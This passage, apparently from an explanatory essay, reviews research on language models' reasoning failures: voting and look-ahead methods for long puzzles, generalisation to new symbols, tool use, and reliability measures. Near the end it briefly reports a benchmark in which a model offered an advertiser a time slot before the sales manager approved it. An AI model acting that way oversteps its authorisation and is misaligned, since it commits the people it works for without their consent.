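A flawless run of that length seems almost impossible under the compounding formula. For an even chance of success, a model could afford only about one error in every 1.5 million moves. But voting reduces errors very quickly when they are independent. If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree, the wrong answer reaches a lead of k votes with probability

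(1 − p)^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If a model gets each move wrong 1% of the time and the required lead is three votes, the formula gives it a 34% chance of completing a million moves without an error. A required lead of four votes raises that chance to 99% and takes little more than four calls per move.

By the same formula, voting makes errors more likely when the model usually gets a move wrong. If the model gets a certain move right only 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins the vote 77% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three, and 98% of the time when it needs a lead of ten. Each call receives only the current position, so later calls can't detect the error.

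Pushkin and Abbé found this problem in Checkers Jumping, another puzzle from the Apple study. A row of n red pieces faces a row of n blue ones across one empty cell, and the two sides must swap places by sliding forward or jumping over a single piece. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, far fewer than Tower of Hanoi with n disks. Pushkin and Abbé barred external tools and put the full strategy in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out.

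OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any single move in the Tower of Hanoi with twelve disks, which takes 4,095 moves. That rate is low enough for voting to work. In Checkers Jumping with twelve pieces a side, which takes only 168 moves, the model got most moves right almost every time but failed on a few of them more than half the time. The number of steps alone can't easily explain why the shorter puzzle was harder.

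Most errors in Checkers Jumping came from writing down the new position, not from choosing the move. When a long block of red pieces gained one more, o4-mini often left one out, which made the board a cell too short. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue piece instead. These are copying errors in repetitive strings. In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, o4-mini's errors were mostly in choosing the move. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers would help, but they did not test this. The prompt that won second prize in the A::B contest also used numbering.

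Different models also failed on largely different moves, so the difficulty depends partly on the model. A model can also sometimes make a move that it often gets wrong. With fifteen pieces a side, GPT-5.2's hardest move was number 63. It got this move right half the time when it started from the position just before it, and every time when it started two moves earlier and played through.

Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, takes advantage of this. It first prompts the model several times for the next move in isolation, and accepts the answer if it is the same every time. If the answers differ, it prompts the model to play eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before. It discards any sequence that conflicts with the moves already made, and chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. The table gives the share of puzzles that o4-mini solved completely.

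| Pieces a side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |

With thirteen pieces, where the simpler methods failed, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with LEAD. It did better than with twelve, even though the puzzle takes 27 more moves. The difference is probably real, because a variant that looked back one position further scored 84% with thirteen pieces and 56% with twelve. Under the compounding formula, the score can rise like this only if individual moves differ in difficulty. With thirteen pieces, o4-mini's score fell from 76% to 28% when Pushkin and Abbé removed the look-ahead, and to zero when the program no longer combined sequences from different starting positions.

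With LEAD, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with thirteen to sixteen pieces and 80% of those with seventeen pieces, which take 323 moves. Both OpenAI models ran at a low reasoning setting, and neither is current, so the results probably underestimate what the strongest models of December 2026 can do. But the main objections to the Apple study don't explain the remaining failures, because every puzzle had a solution and no call needed a long answer.

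The gains require many more tokens. With thirteen pieces, o4-mini used about 460,000 tokens per puzzle at one call per move, 1.5 million with voting and 7 million with LEAD. GPT-5.2 used 43.5 million with seventeen pieces, where the program needed many more votes to avoid choosing a wrong move.

It's also debatable whether these results count as the model's own success. VictorTaelin's contest required a single response, while in LEAD an ordinary program keeps track of the position, repeats the request and counts the votes. The model supplies individual moves, and the dependable procedure is partly in the program. But people who do long calculations rely on similar help. To show what humans can do, VictorTaelin cited the Mathematical Tables Project, whose workers multiplied twenty-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy. They followed worksheets that broke each calculation into simple operations,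 and others checked their results.

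## The view that models do not carry rules over to new symbols and combinations

Some researchers argue that models often can't use the rules they have learned in an unfamiliar puzzle. In their view, a model learns a rule together with the symbols, combinations and lengths in its training data, and the rule stops working when these change. Better prompts and outside programs can make a model more dependable on a long puzzle, but that doesn't show that it could apply its rules to a new one.

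This view concerns compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of parts and rules learned separately. Suppose a model has learned to shift each letter 13 places, which turns APPL into NCCY, and to rotate a string by moving its first letter to the end, which turns APPL into PPLA. If a prompt asks it to shift APPL and then rotate the result, the model should write NCCY and then CCYN, even if it never practised the two operations in that order, because a person who understood both would need no more examples.

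This view dates to at least 2018, when Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. Networks that had learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" usually failed on "jump twice". In 2023, Dziri and colleagues argued in *Faith and Fate* that transformers solve multi-step problems, such as long multiplication, by matching them to pieces of solutions from their training data.

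### Training small models on shifts and rotations

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this view with the same two operations. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what each one had been trained on. A typical prompt contained a four-letter string and two labels, F1 for the shift of 13 and F2 for the rotation. The model had to write the result of the first operation, then the final answer.

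Two labels make four possible pairs. The models got everything right when tested on pairs from training. The table shows the results for a pair that was missing from training.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Written step right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
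| F2 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the models carried out the first operation correctly and then continued with the wrong one. For example, a model that had trained only on F1 F2 received HUSP with the labels F1 F1. It correctly shifted the letters to UHFC, but then rotated them to HFCU instead of shifting them back to HUSP. The 0.01% was luck, because for a few strings, such as ANAN, shifting and rotating both give NANA, so the wrong operation leads to the right answer. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or about 0.006%.

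The last two rows show right answers with wrong steps. A shift changes the letters and a rotation changes their places, so APPL becomes CCYN in either order. The models applied the operations in the order used in training and still reached the right answer. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the shift with an operation that reverses the string. The order now matters, because rotating and then reversing APPL gives ALPP, while reversing and then rotating gives PPAL. When the order was swapped, accuracy fell to 0% for both the steps and the answers.

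Changes in length caused similar failures. Models trained only on four-letter strings got none right with two, three, five or six letters. Given IGLLQ, one wrote TYYV instead of TYYDV. It left out the D, leaving four letters. Another model had trained only on problems with two operations. When the prompt asked for a single shift of AABD, it wrote four extra letters and then the correct answer, NNOQ, but went on to shift that back to AABD.

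Some of the failures in the study were unavoidable. The prompts never explain the labels, so a model can learn what F1 means only from examples. In several tests, one or both labels had not appeared in training, so no solver could have known what to do. The study also tested changes in format by inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the prompt, but deleting a label changes the task itself.

The missing-pair test is fairer, but its training examples also fit a simpler rule. If a model is trained only on F1 F2, F2 F1 and F2 F2, then F2 always follows F1, so the model can ignore the second label whenever the first is F1. The results suggest that the models learned this rule. A person would probably read the two labels separately, but would also know from ordinary life that instructions can repeat.

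The habit was also easy to train out of the models. They learned the missing pair quickly once it made up about 15 in every 100,000 training examples. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a patch that slightly widens the range of examples the model has trained on. But a model that learns a new pair from so few strings and then handles other strings correctly is presumably reusing an operation it already had.

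It's doubtful how far these results apply to frontier models. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and argue that the match between training and test matters more than size. They also tested the larger Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, which scored 8.52% and 0.01% on missing combinations, but they first trained both on the task for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples counting repeats. That much narrow training could easily have caused the same failure. Someone who asks a current model to shift a string twice explains the rule in English, and the model has trained on a huge variety of instructions. The symbol puzzles in Humanity's First Exam are much closer to that situation, and the strongest models solve nearly all of them.

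### Linguistics puzzles in a new spelling

A second way to test the view is to give a full-sized model a puzzle with the same logic but unfamiliar symbols. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives some words or phrases in a language with their translations. The solver must work out the language's rules and use them to translate something new. In one question, the solver must translate "your iguana" into Ulwa, with "your" in the plural. The word for iguana is "kahma", and the right answer puts "mana" inside it to make "kahmanama". Claude Opus 4.1 answered "kahmana".

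The researchers respelled each language by exchanging its letters, but a random exchange could remove the patterns needed to solve the puzzle. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is "-siz" after e or i and "-suz" after o or u, so a solver can notice that the vowel in the ending resembles the vowel before it. To preserve this clue, a new spelling could swap the pair e, i with the pair o, u but could not split either pair. Experts wrote rules like this for every problem. They also treated letter combinations such as "th" as single units and left names and recognisable loanwords unchanged. Each problem got up to six new spellings, for a total of 6,995 questions and answers, including the originals.

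The best models scored about 59% on the original problems. GPT-5 had the top score on the respelled problems, 48%. It solved 81% of the easiest ones and less than 31% of the hardest. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the test doesn't show how GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 would do.

Part of the 11-point fall comes from lost knowledge of the language, rather than a failure to carry rules over to new symbols. The original scores were probably too high, because a model that already knows a language doesn't need to work out its rules. When Khouja and colleagues removed the clues from the prompt, GPT-4o still translated "A doctor went to Wales" correctly into Welsh. Without clues, it got 8% of the original questions right and 2% of the respelled ones. The largest losses were in widely spoken languages, including 59 points for the Japanese problem. The respelled score is therefore the better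 estimate of how well a model finds and uses an unfamiliar rule. Memorised answers can't fully explain the gap, since scores fell by a similar amount on five problems not yet published online.

People also do slightly worse with the new spellings. The researchers randomly assigned 172 people to an original or respelled version of one of six easier problems, and the respelling lowered their scores by 5.7 percentage points. On the same six problems, the models' average score fell by 8.6 points, from 45% to 37%, but the reasoning models' average fell by only 5.8. Six problems are too few for a precise comparison, but this is the only part of the study that compares models and people on the same material, and the reasoning models adapted to the new symbols about as well as people did.

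GPT-5's score falls from 48% on average to 29% if only its worst spelling of each question counts. Some of that drop would happen even if the spelling made no difference, because occasional random errors would make the worst of six attempts score lower than the average.

Khouja and colleagues also considered whether models fail because the new spellings produce awkward tokens. They tested Aya-23-35B, an open-weight multilingual model, which scored 5.0% on respelled problems. It scored 4.5% with dashes between the letters and 3.5% with every letter as its own token. Separating the letters didn't help, but this model already failed about 95% of the questions, so tokenisation could still matter for a stronger model.

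These problems also require the solver to discover the rule, which is harder than applying a stated one. For two of the problems, the researchers gave four models written guidance on the steps, based on the original spelling. The models' average score on the respelled versions rose from 66% to 76%. This figure is rough because it covers only two problems, but it suggests that the models made some mistakes because they hadn't found the rule, and that they could use it in a new spelling once they had it.

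### Small changes to easy problems

Changes to everyday problems can also expose a rule that works only in familiar settings. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, slightly edited 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious. In one puzzle, when two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. A group of 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons can never all become the same colour, but proving this takes some mathematics. The edited version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of the chameleons end up maroon.

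The researchers also wrote versions of 64 of the puzzles that kept the easy logic but changed the setting, for example to football fans who change teams when they meet. The table gives the percentage of right answers for five of the models.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
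| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model in the study did better when the easy problem looked less like the famous one. The models often repeated parts of the famous solution. On the chameleon question, o1 gave the right answer but reached it by adapting the proof for the original puzzle, without noticing that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. Carrying a solution over to a problem where it doesn't belong fits the view that models favour probable answers at least as well as it fits the view that they don't carry rules over. The effect was also weaker in the newest model tested, OpenAI's o3, which lost no accuracy on these 64 puzzles, although on all 97 it fell from 87.6% on the originals to 74.2% on the easy versions.

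Malek and colleagues also changed the names of the variables in logic formulas, which is closer to changing the symbols in a rewriting puzzle. The models had to pick the negation of a formula from four options. The variables were single letters, words for describing films, or random strings of 20 characters. The results varied by model, although Malek and colleagues write that models always did best with letters. On the largest formulas, o1 scored 75% with letters, 80% with film words and 62% with random strings, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82%, 68% and 82%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 15% on the smallest formulas, which is worse than guessing, but 82% on the largest ones with letters. That looks more like a problem with the format of its answers than with its logic. Random strings are also harder to copy, so a lower score with them need not mean that the model failed to apply the rule to new names.

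A cleaner test changes only the numbers in a puzzle. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is always M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 attempted the puzzle 60 times with each of four sets of small numbers. Its success rate was close to zero for one set and 100% for another.

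The researchers ruled out some simple explanations by changing the final question. In one variant, they asked "How many girls are there in total?", which has the same answer, M + 1, and requires recognizing that Alice is a girl. Models solved this and two other easy variants without large swings in accuracy, so they could read the sentence and do the addition. Early reasoning models, including o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did much better on the main puzzles, but their accuracy still varied strongly between versions that should have been equally hard.

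This is better evidence for the view than the chameleon puzzles. A solver who understands that the answer is one more than the number of sisters should be able to apply that rule to any small number. The models either were not quite using the rule or used it only when something else in the prompt led them to it.

All of these models are now out of date. Current ones are still sensitive to small changes, but on far fewer questions. When they failed a question on Humanity's First Exam, they usually failed only one version of it, though the versions differ in more than their numbers. The strongest models solve most of the exam's questions in every version.

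### Decoding ciphers that were not in the training data

If neural networks could use rules only in the combinations they had practised, they should fail at ciphers with new keys. In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) trained a transformer with 85 million parameters to solve cryptograms, the newspaper puzzles in which a scrambled alphabet replaces the usual one. The solver has to work out this alphabet, the key, from the coded text alone. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, far too many to memorise.

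Shen and Smith trained copies of the model on limited sets of alphabets and tested them on new ones. The copy trained on 1,000 alphabets did well in training but failed to decode new ones reliably, while the copy trained on 1,500 decoded new ones almost perfectly. The main version, trained with a random alphabet for every example, made errors on 1.09% of characters in texts shorter than 128 characters and 0.06% in longer ones. It decodes a whole text in a single forward pass, with no written steps.

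This is compositional generalisation in a fairly strict sense. Across 1,500 random alphabets, each code letter stood for each real letter about 58 times on average. The model had therefore practised with every pairing, but each test combined 26 pairings in a new way.

ALICE's design helped, though. Before choosing its answer, ALICE averages its internal representations of all the places where a code letter occurs, so the same letter can never decode in two different ways. Chatbots don't have this safeguard. ALICE also receives each letter separately and handles only one type of puzzle. Its early layers mostly pick up on how often letters occur, and its later layers form words. Relying on probable English in this way causes errors in a shift cipher with a stated key, but it is a sensible way to find a key that isn't given.

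Shen and Smith report that GPT-5 failed to solve a short cryptogram of "SIMPLICITY SAVES STRENGTH". In one conversation it answered "UNDERSTAND YOUR LIMITS", whose last two words are too short to fit the code, and in another it gave up after nearly eight minutes. ALICE got all but two letters right. This is weak evidence about GPT-5 in general, because it is only one puzzle and its 26 characters are fewer than the roughly 30 a solver needs to determine a single answer.

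Petruzzellis and colleagues also built a specialised network with separate parts for choosing a piece of a formula, working out its value and putting the result back. After training on simpler formulas, it could simplify more complex ones. It did much better than GPT-4o and at least as well as the 2024 preview of o1. Like ALICE, it shows that neural networks can learn transferable rules, but its designers built the steps of the procedure into it.

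### Signs of abstract symbols inside a language model

General language models may develop something similar without a special design. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examined how Llama 3 70B completes simple patterns. A prompt might contain "cat lamp cat", "tree fish tree" and then "moon desk". The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be "moon", whereas in an ABB pattern it would be "desk". The model was right 95% of the time on patterns made of random tokens, where it couldn't rely on words that often occur together.

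They traced the model's answers to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Heads in the early layers compare the third item of each example with the first two and mark it as an A or a B, depending on which it matches. Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict that the next item should be, say, an A. Heads in the later layers then find which word is the A in the unfinished example, and the model writes "moon".

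To check this account, Yang and colleagues compared examples such as "cat lamp cat" (ABA) and "lamp cat cat" (ABB). Both end in "cat", but it is the A in the first and the B in the second. When the researchers copied the model's internal activity at the final "cat" from one prompt into the other, the model shifted towards the answer for the other pattern. Since the word was the same in both prompts, the copied activity must have included information about the word's role in the pattern.

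This contradicts the strongest version of the view, that a model's rules always stay tied to particular symbols. But completing ABA only requires noticing that two items match, while most rewriting puzzles require more, such as knowing which letter comes four places later or applying a rule again to its own result. Yang and colleagues also studied how a model finds a pattern from examples, and it may follow a written instruction differently.

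In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on the same kind of pattern, then altered the internal activity that marked an item as A or B. If a network used that mark, its answer should switch to the one for the other pattern. With 100 different tokens in training, the answer switched 5% of the time when networks were trained on two patterns and 95% of the time when they were trained on ten. With 500 tokens, the rate was nearly 100% even with two patterns.

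The networks trained with little variety could still complete new examples of the usual kind, but they seemed to use a different method. Li and Webb showed this by training some networks with half the tokens appearing only as A and half only as B, then reversing the roles in the test. Networks with a small vocabulary failed, while those with a large one did well. The design of the network mattered much less than the data. Even a simple network with no attention heads gave the answer that fit the reversed roles every time when it was trained on 10,000 tokens.

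This may explain why Zhao and colleagues' models failed and ALICE succeeded. Zhao's models practised at most three combinations of two operations, while ALICE needed between 1,000 and 1,500 alphabets before it could handle new ones. Li and Webb do not make this comparison, and they say it is unclear how their results apply to large models with mixed training data. Their networks also reproduced only the first of the three stages in Llama. If the results do apply, frontier models should have fewer problems of this kind because their training is varied.

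The exceptions should then be rules that appear in training text in only a few forms. Alphabetical order is an obvious candidate because it almost never changes. This is one reason researchers use shuffled alphabets in letter-string analogies (puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?").

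## The view that the ability is present but used unreliably

When a model fails on a new version of a puzzle, it may lack the rule, or it may have the rule but not always use it. People who favour the latter explanation are mostly replying to a familiar argument:

- The puzzle is trivial.
- Anything that can reason would solve it.
- The model gets it wrong.
- Therefore the model doesn't reason.

### Doubts about the premises

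Puzzles are called trivial when people find them easy. Adding a letter after every e is trivial for someone who can see the letters, but a model that reads tokens has to recover them first. When Kelly and colleagues compared 19 types of question for Humanity's First Exam, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction questions, which models almost always solved.

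People who can reason also get easy questions wrong. When four people had to list the capital letters in a sentence, three added or left out a letter. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to the people rather than the questions, but nobody would conclude that these people can't reason. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a double standard in tests of grammar, where researchers may excuse human slips but expect near-perfect scores from a model before crediting it with the same knowledge.

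Claims that a model fails a puzzle often rest on one attempt. A model that fails one try in four is inconsistent, and its three successes still need an explanation. How much they prove depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, but there are about 8 billion seven-letter strings, so a model that decodes one correctly almost certainly didn't guess. On such a puzzle, one success is better evidence for an ability than one failure is against it. That ability may not be the one the puzzle was meant to test, though, since the model could have remembered the answer or used a shortcut.

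Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (an underlying capacity) from performance (how someone does on a particular occasion). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and lists tokenisation, prompt format and output limits among the factors that can affect performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence.

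Taken too far, this reply would attribute every failure to an incidental cause, and no result could count against the ability. A fair test is to remove the suspected cause and see whether the model succeeds. Sometimes it does. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model's accuracy at inserting letters rose from 21.2% to 85% when it could reason before answering.

In other cases, a model gets the same prompt wrong on every attempt, even at its highest thinking setting. Such prompts account for about half of the shortfall in the family scores on Humanity's First Exam, and "unreliable" does not describe those failures. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) similarly distinguishes decisive failure from performance that looks adequate but is unstable.

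### Sotala's argument from generalisation

Kaj Sotala made a more careful version of the argument in 2025, in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. Sotala expected that a little training would fix each failure, and didn't claim that models were incapable of the simple tasks they failed. But models had already trained on many similar tasks, Sotala argued, and if that training didn't generalise to problems that a schoolchild could often solve, it was doubtful that models could handle anything really new.

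One example was a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three grid. The goal was to reach a target position in as few moves as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves, and pieces disappeared from its diagrams and reappeared, although its written reasoning indicated that it had double-checked the solution several times. GPT-4.5 gave the minimum as 30 moves, when the correct answer is 15.

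Claude did solve the puzzle when Sotala first asked how to approach such problems in general. It described a suitable algorithm, and once it had the positions, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. Sotala described a common kind of failure in which a model can name the best method if asked but doesn't use it otherwise.

Sotala's position is close to the view that the ability is present but used unreliably, but the two differ on how much the unreliability matters. Sotala considers choosing a method without a hint part of reasoning, because new problems don't come with hints. Someone who thinks the ability is present would say that Claude already had it and that better training could teach Claude when to use it.

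A commenter tried the puzzle by hand, using only typed text, to see what it was like for a model. The commenter made several mistakes, including confusing the current position with the target, but eventually found a 15-move solution, the shortest possible because the distances between the pieces' starting and final squares add up to 15. Seeing the grid laid out on a screen made the task easier, but the commenter also noticed the mistakes and went back. Claude was much worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes. When Sotala asked about a faulty move, it corrected part of the description but kept the illegal move. Claude's failure to notice its mistakes supports Sotala's argument better than the mistakes themselves do.

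Sotala was at first 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the situation, but lowered this to at most 30% after a discussion in the comments. Sotala made the change after thinking of general checks a model could learn, such as whether anything it had just written contradicted something earlier.

Sotala also said in advance that later success on the same tasks would not count as evidence, since developers might train on them. That is reasonable, but it means the argument needs testing on new questions. Humanity's First Exam provides some. Most of the models tested are newer than the questions, and Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of the 544 prompts private. The top five models still got more than 95% of attempts right. This counts against Sotala's expectation that models would keep failing in the same ways on tasks they hadn't trained on.

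### Writing a procedure and running it by hand

Claude's success with a program shows how different it is to write a procedure and to carry it out. A program for A::B, the puzzle with facing # signs, states each rule once, but running it by hand means finding the right pairs and copying everything else correctly, over and over. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, measured the gap on 40 kinds of problem, including arithmetic, sorting and string tasks. Six models answered each problem in three ways:

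| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in ordinary language | 17.2% |
| The model writes a program and works out its result by hand | 17.4% |
| A computer runs the same program | 48.8% |

Writing the method as code made almost no difference unless a computer ran the code. In 33.1% of cases, the program was correct but the model got the wrong answer when it worked through the program itself. That is about two thirds of the cases with a correct program. In only 1.6% of cases, the program gave a wrong answer but the model got the right one by working through it.

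These results show that a model can write a correct procedure and still fail to follow it. But the programs also failed more than half the time, so the results don't show that execution is the only problem. The six models were small or old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the gap is probably much narrower for the strongest models of December 2026.

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) explains the gap by arguing that models learn to recite procedures by training on instructional texts and to carry them out by training on worked examples, with little connection between the two skills. Its evidence is that instructions and calculations form separate clusters in a model's internal representations. This is weak support, because a model could represent the two kinds of text differently even if it were good at turning one into the other.

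In principle, a model could solve these puzzles reliably. According to *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026), a transformer that writes out its steps can simulate ordinary programs with little extra computation.

People also make mistakes when they carry out procedures they understand. A programmer who can write a correct sorting program would make mistakes sorting ten thousand names by hand, but nobody would conclude that the programmer doesn't understand sorting.

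This is also why tests such as the A::B contest don't allow code. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), which used an eight-tile sliding puzzle, excluded code tools because with them the test would measure whether a model can write valid code. A search program would also hide whether the model could plan and keep track of the board. The ban makes sense for finding out what a model can do unaided, but less sense for finding out only whether an assistant can solve the puzzle.

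### What models do with a code tool

There is little direct evidence on how the newest models handle rewriting puzzles with a code tool, partly because the tests don't allow one. Commenters reported in 2025 that o1 and o3 solved Sotala's sliding puzzle by writing and running a search program, without being asked the general question that Claude had needed.

Some models use code less consistently than others. *From Proof to Program* (2025) tested models on maths problems chosen to encourage code use. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of them and GPT-5 on 73.7%. Even when a model runs code, it may do so only to check what it has already worked out, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes for a Qwen reasoning model using Python. On a long rewriting puzzle, this check would still catch a dropped symbol if the model accepted the program's result over its own.

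Models sometimes fail to use a tool even when they clearly need it. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models look-up tools and 750 questions about subjects such as finance and medicine. The tools returned values that differed from what a model was likely to remember, so a model that answered from memory would be wrong. The models skipped the tool on 12% to 29% of the questions, although their instructions explained when to use it. These rates may not carry over to code and letter puzzles, because the study tested only look-up tools and none of the models is among the current leaders. But a voice model made a similar mistake in the "seventeen" video, where it answered a letter-counting question itself instead of passing it to a stronger model. Models may be least likely to get help with questions that look easy.

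Trusting a tool too much causes errors as well. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), seven models solved maths word problems with a code tool that returned numbers of the wrong size. On problems that a model had solved without the tool, it adopted the false result 21% of the time on average. The rates ranged from 0.3% to 36%, so some models did check whether the result made sense. Code tools rarely return false results in practice, but a model would face much the same problem if it misread a rule and a working tool ran the resulting program.

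### How much depends on writing out the steps

A model without a code tool can still write out its work, and testing it without this step shows how much of its ability depends on writing. Kelly and colleagues tested two Google models at settings that used no thinking tokens. The table compares them with GPT-6.2 Astra, which used only a few thinking tokens at its low setting. The scores cover the whole exam, including the picture questions.

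| Model and setting | Average thinking tokens | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Families right every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 204 | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 14 | 94.9% | 97.9% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 1,838 | 94.1% | 96.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, low | 0 | 88.7% | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, high | 3,473 | 83.8% | 90.9% | 44.7% |
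| Gemini 3.6 Flash, minimal | 0 | 55.0% | 71.2% | 8.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra fits the view well, since it only becomes less consistent with less thinking. Gemini 3.6 Flash fits much less well, because without thinking there are also many prompts that it can no longer solve within four tries. Its written steps are part of how it solves the problem, so saying that it has the ability without them would be misleading.

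Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's setting reduced its score by 42.4 points on the question group that includes the symbol puzzles, but by only 3.1 points on the picture questions. The picture score probably fell less because written steps can't correct a misread picture.

The table may understate how much models depend on written steps, because Kelly and colleagues did not require models to give only the final answer. A model that used no thinking tokens could still work through the problem in its visible answer. But thinking adds little when a model already gets a task right almost every time. Larni and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B did about equally well on short character tasks with and without thinking.

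### Hard proofs and easy mistakes

These models' mathematical results are hard to reconcile with the claim that they don't reason. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been working on since the 1970s. The conjecture says that in any network of dots and lines, except those with a section attached by only a single line, one can choose a set of loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. Yet the same model was right every time on only 54.2% of the families in Humanity's First Exam.

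The prompt for the proof fits the view that models have abilities they don't always use. It included instructions to share the work among up to 64 agents and to keep going for at least eight hours before giving up. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said most of the prompt was there to get the model to put in the effort.

Kelly and colleagues cite machine-checked work from late 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. That work also had to meet a strict standard, because a program such as Lean rejects a proof that merely resembles other proofs and accepts one only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules.

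The contrast shows that failing an easy puzzle doesn't mean a model can't reason. It also shows that these systems can produce long, exact strings of symbols, because a proof in Lean is one. Sotala expected models to produce few novel results, and that prediction was wrong for mathematics. A defender of the prediction could reply that the cycle double cover proof mostly combined methods people had already tried, but a lot of human mathematics does the same.

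Models can produce these proofs without being reliable, because proving a theorem takes only one success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which the checker will identify. A model can also learn from the rejected attempts. In *FormalProofBench* (2026), a test of graduate-level proofs, models that ran more code to check their work tended to succeed more often, though the correlation was modest and GPT-5 did well with very few checks. Someone who asks a chatbot to rewrite a string usually gets one attempt and no checker.

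### Unreliability as a limit on ability

Critics can accept all of this and still object that users can't predict which easy step will fail. If so, solving a puzzle most of the time shows less ability than it appears to.

Two models can be equally accurate but differ in how consistently they solve the same puzzle. Suppose one always solves the same nine puzzles out of ten, while the other has a 90% chance of solving each. Both average 90% accuracy, but a user can learn which puzzle the first model fails and avoid it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. The first model scores 1 and the second scores 0.64.

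Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 five times each on two sets of practical tasks. Accuracy rose a lot over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The models' confidence became better calibrated, so answers given with 80% confidence were right closer to 80% of the time. Better calibration doesn't necessarily help a user find the errors. If a model gives 90% confidence for every answer and gets 90% right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. On one of the two sets, models had not become noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

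A user's own sense of difficulty doesn't help much either. On Humanity's First Exam, models averaged 89% on the questions that all four people solved and 93% on those that only three solved. The wording of an answer is also an uncertain guide to whether it is right. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative on 7% of the prompts they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 39% for Anthropic's. Kelly and colleagues did not record how often models hedged when they were right, so hedging may not be a useful warning even from Anthropic's models.

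For this reason, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) argues that users should care more about predictability than reliability. A calculator that always failed on numbers longer than eight digits would still be useful, because people would know when not to trust it.

The problem gets worse when a mistake takes effect before anyone can check it. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated office jobs that were technically easy but required judgement about other people. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, solved 84% of the tasks in at least one of three runs but only 50% in all three. It handled one task correctly in one run, but in the other two it offered an advertiser a new time slot before the sales manager had approved it. These tasks have little to do with rewriting symbols, and the failures were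 mostly of judgement. But they show why a user might not care that the model can do the job, since a correction doesn't undo an email that a customer has already read.

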